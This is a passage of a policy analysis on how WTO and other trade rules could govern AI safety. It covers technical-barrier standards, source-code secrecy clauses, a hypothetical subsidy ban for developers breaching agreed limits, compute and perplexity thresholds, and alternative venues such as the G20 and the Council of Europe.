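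If J's rule follows a relevant international standard, the TBT Agreement presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The main committee for AI standards, run jointly by two international standards bodies, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more, according to Azevedo. One published standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can be certified under it and still build a model with dangerous abilities, so J might want to go further. Article 2.4 lets J depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its goal, and Article 2.10 lets it skip the advance comment period when an urgent safety problem arises.

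The TBT Agreement applies to goods. A model inside a robot falls under it, but a chatbot that people use over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The services agreement, the GATS, has its own exceptions for health and security, and it limits governments mainly in sectors they have promised to open. Of the 141 national schedules, 84 contain promises on computer services. Governments without such promises have more freedom to keep out a foreign AI service they consider unsafe.

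### Source-code secrecy

Some trade agreements forbid governments to demand a program's source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, for example, bars a party from requiring access to the code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting another party's software into its market. The rule protects companies from governments that might pass their secrets to local rivals. It could also obstruct a regulator that wants to examine an AI system before its release.

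The agreement has an exception for specific investigations, inspections and court proceedings, provided that the authorities guard against unauthorised disclosure. If Canadian officials suspected that an American model helped its users make nerve gas, they could demand the code to investigate. A law that made every foreign developer hand over its code before release would be harder to defend, because the exception is for specific cases. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a narrower ban, which covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

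These clauses probably obstruct safety testing less than they first appear. A large model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and it is unclear whether weights count as source code. Testers can also learn a lot by prompting the model. The clauses matter more if a regulator needs to know how a developer trained a model or whether the developer's monitoring software works.

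The Agreement on Electronic Commerce among some WTO members does not add to the problem. Azevedo reports that its negotiators left out source code and cross-border data flows because they could not agree on them. The agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, consumer protection and cybersecurity, and it is unclear whether it applies to AI. Azevedo also counts five trade and digital agreements with provisions on AI, most of which only encourage cooperation.

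### A clause modelled on the fisheries bans

No government has proposed applying the design of the 2022 Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies to AI, but a hypothetical clause might read: *no member shall subsidise computing for a developer that a designated safety body finds in breach of agreed limits.* As in the fisheries agreement, a finding made outside the WTO would trigger the ban, so trade officials would not have to judge the technical question.

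Much then depends on who makes the finding. A coastal state has a reason to catch a foreign trawler, because it loses the fish, and it can send a patrol boat. AI has no close equivalent to the coastal state, because a country that an AI model harms usually has no access to the data centre where the developer trained the model.

| Who makes the finding | What it can examine | Why it might not act |
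|---|---|---|
| The developer's home regulator | Training records, hardware and staff | Its government wants the developer to win |
| A government whose people use the model | The model's behaviour | Its people and firms want to keep the service |
| An international inspectorate | Whatever governments let it see | Governments fear that it will leak secrets |

The home government may also pay the subsidy, in which case it would judge the legality of its own payments, as a coastal state does when it assesses a stock that its own fleet fishes. Trager and colleagues propose an international body to check the home regulator's work, but that body would certify or reject a whole country. If the clause relied on its decisions, rejecting a country would end subsidies for its careful developers as well as the reckless one.

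Members would also have to decide whether the body's findings bind governments that do not belong to it. The fisheries agreement leaves this unclear for regional fisheries bodies.

### What inspectors could see

Trager and colleagues would require licences for large models, the firms that train them, and big data centres. Their example thresholds are 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. Data centres would account for their chips and report customers that train the most advanced models.

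With these two numbers, a developer could need a licence for a model trained in a data centre that has no duty to report it. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, a centre with just under 1,000 chips performs almost 10^18 a second and could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about 12 days. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same centre more than three years, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger centre or would have to split the work. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider how close together chips are and how well they are connected, to stop developers from splitting runs among small centres.

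The subsidy could also be hard to find. A city's computing vouchers or a utility's cheap power may appear only in local accounts if the WTO report is missing or incomplete. The clause would need its own definition of a subsidy, because the SCM Agreement largely does not cover support for computing services.

### Where to set the limit

Negotiators could easily agree on a written description of the models the clause covers, but it would be hard to apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares 20 jurisdictions, 17 of which define the class of models they govern. Fifteen of the 17 describe the model or name the kind of content it produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, define the class by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold.

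Numerical limits are usually based on the amount of computing used in training, which officials can estimate from chips, time and electricity. This measure is becoming less reliable. Most of the Claude models that the American developer Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they appeared, so a limit of 10^26 would have missed them. A limit of 10^24 would catch more, but it would also catch many weaker models and give inspectors far more work.

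Trager and colleagues recognised in 2023 that any such threshold would need adjusting as methods improve. If better methods divide the computing needed for a given ability by *g* each year, a fixed threshold is too high after *t* years by a factor of

g^t.

If *g* were 3, a value invented for illustration, the threshold would be more than 35 times too high after three years and three months, the time the fisheries agreement took to gather its acceptances. Members could let the safety body update the threshold. But governments may hesitate to accept limits that somebody else can change, having watched India lose disputes over duties on smartphones, which barely existed when it made its tariff commitments.

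Some researchers would rather measure what training achieves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or word fragment that actually comes next, its average loss over *N* fragments is

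L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, and developers could easily game it. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, which loss does not register.

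Evidence from open-weight models, which anyone can download, supports the objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that models at the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (range 35 to 75%). At that rate, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading developers' closed models, especially if a cap led those developers to focus on other methods. A cap might still slow progress enough to be useful, but a trade panel would struggle to treat it as a boundary between safe and unsafe models.

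### Developers outside the deal and developers with money

Any government could refuse to accept the clause and go on subsidising. AI developers in that country could then sell over the internet to customers everywhere, including in countries that had accepted it. A coalition could instead wait for a critical mass of members before bringing the clause into force, as the Information Technology Agreement did. This looks feasible because a few large economies, above all the United States and China, have most of the capacity to develop advanced AI. For the same reason, the deal would achieve little unless both the United States and China joined.

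The clause's penalty is also weak. Let *S* be the yearly subsidy, *T* the number of years for which the developer loses it, *q* the chance of a finding, and *G* what the developer expects to gain by breaking the limit. The threat works only if

qST > G.

Suppose a leading developer spends 10 billion dollars a year on computing, and subsidies for power and land cover 300 million of that. A finding that it broke the limit would stop the subsidies for two years, and the developer estimates a 50% chance of such a finding. Its expected loss is half of 600 million dollars, or 300 million. If breaking the limit would bring in 2 billion, the developer has no financial reason to comply.

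A start-up that pays for 30% of its computing with city vouchers might go bankrupt without them. The clause would therefore most affect the developers least able to build the most dangerous systems. In fishing, by contrast, some distant-water fleets could not afford to sail without public money. The AI clause would still stop governments from funding a breach of safety rules, which might slow a race between states, but a rich company could still pay for a breach itself.

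Losing access to chips or customers would hurt such a company much more. Trager and colleagues rely on those penalties, and a handful of governments control the specialised supply chains for AI chips. Trade law would only need to permit the restrictions, but WTO rules generally discourage export bans, so those governments would have to defend them under the exceptions for safety or security.

### What the WTO could contribute

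The WTO has some advantages as a host for AI safety rules. No member has ever left, so a safety rule there would reach countries that might ignore a new organisation. Its rules already cover trade in chips and in the services that run on them. A government that wins a dispute can, in principle, retaliate against the loser's exports, which few other international bodies allow. Members are also used to reporting draft regulations and answering questions about them, though many neglect their subsidy reports.

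The dispute system is weaker than it looks, since a losing government can stall a case by appealing to an Appellate Body with no judges. Even a working system would be poorly suited to irreversible harm. WTO remedies require a government to end a violation, which can help with overfishing because many fish stocks recover once fishing eases. But if a developer releases a dangerous model's weights and people copy them, a ruling two years later cannot undo the release. Governments could also invoke the security exception, since they increasingly treat advanced AI as a matter of national security.

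WTO members also take a long time to agree on rules. They took 21 years to move from the Doha mandate to a partial deal on fisheries subsidies, even though scientists understood the problem well at the start. ChatGPT, which introduced generative AI to the general public, appeared in November 2022, five months after ministers adopted that deal and almost three years before it took effect.

The Yaoundé conference of March 2026 suggests that members' capacity to negotiate has not improved. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* reports that ministers settled on an agenda for WTO reform but made its adoption depend on a deal about digital trade. They had to decide how long to extend a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded books. The United States wanted a permanent ban, several developing countries refused, and a compromise of four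 to six years also failed. Ministers sent both issues back to Geneva, and the ban lapsed.

Deciding whether to tax a download is far simpler than deciding how capable an AI model should be allowed to be. By October, no official WTO negotiation had made real progress for at least two years, according to Trade β Blog. In its *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026), Peter Ungphakorn attributes this to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs. Small delegations complained that they could not keep up with all the reform meetings.

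Smaller groups of members have had trouble too. In October the United States criticised the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for accepting deposit of the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which remains outside the WTO's rulebook. The EU defended her right to accept it. A coalition that wanted the WTO to look after an AI safety agreement could expect a similar dispute, even if it asked nothing of the other members.

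Work in the technical committees has gone better. At Yaoundé, ministers approved further work to help developing countries use the TBT Agreement, for instance through longer periods to comment on new rules. Members could already discuss AI safety tests in the TBT Committee without a new mandate.

### Other places to make the rules

Britain wants to start with the G20, a forum of the largest economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the group to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and the compact would not need the approval of all 166 WTO members. But the G20 has no tribunal, and it can easily drop a commitment, as its silence on fossil fuel subsidies in 2025 showed.

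The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has already produced a treaty on AI, which Azevedo describes as the first binding one. The treaty's first ten signatories, in 2024, included the United States, Britain and the EU, but not China. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes no trade penalties.

| Venue | Strength | Weakness for AI safety |
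|---|---|---|
| WTO | Nearly worldwide, with binding trade rules | Any member can block a new rule |
| G20 and the proposed Manchester Compact | Includes the main AI powers | No means of enforcement |
| Council of Europe treaty | Binding and already written | China has not signed, and there are no trade penalties |
| Developers' common limits | Quick to change | Each developer would judge itself |
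| A new certification body | Could combine inspection with market access | Does not exist, and needs the main AI powers |

Trager and colleagues also consider an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could send inspectors and refer violations to the UN Security Council, but they consider that route too slow and too political. They also discuss a scientific panel like the one on climate change, which could build agreement about the risks without enforcing anything. They suggest that a club of like-minded countries could start sooner and share secrets more easily, but it would have less legitimacy and compliance outside it would be weaker.

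These venues could be combined. A club or a new body could write a safety standard through an open process, and members could base their product rules on it. If WTO panels accepted it as a relevant international standard, the TBT Agreement's presumption would cover those rules. This would need no new WTO agreement, but it would protect only rules on goods. A government restricting a foreign chatbot would still depend on the exceptions in the GATS.
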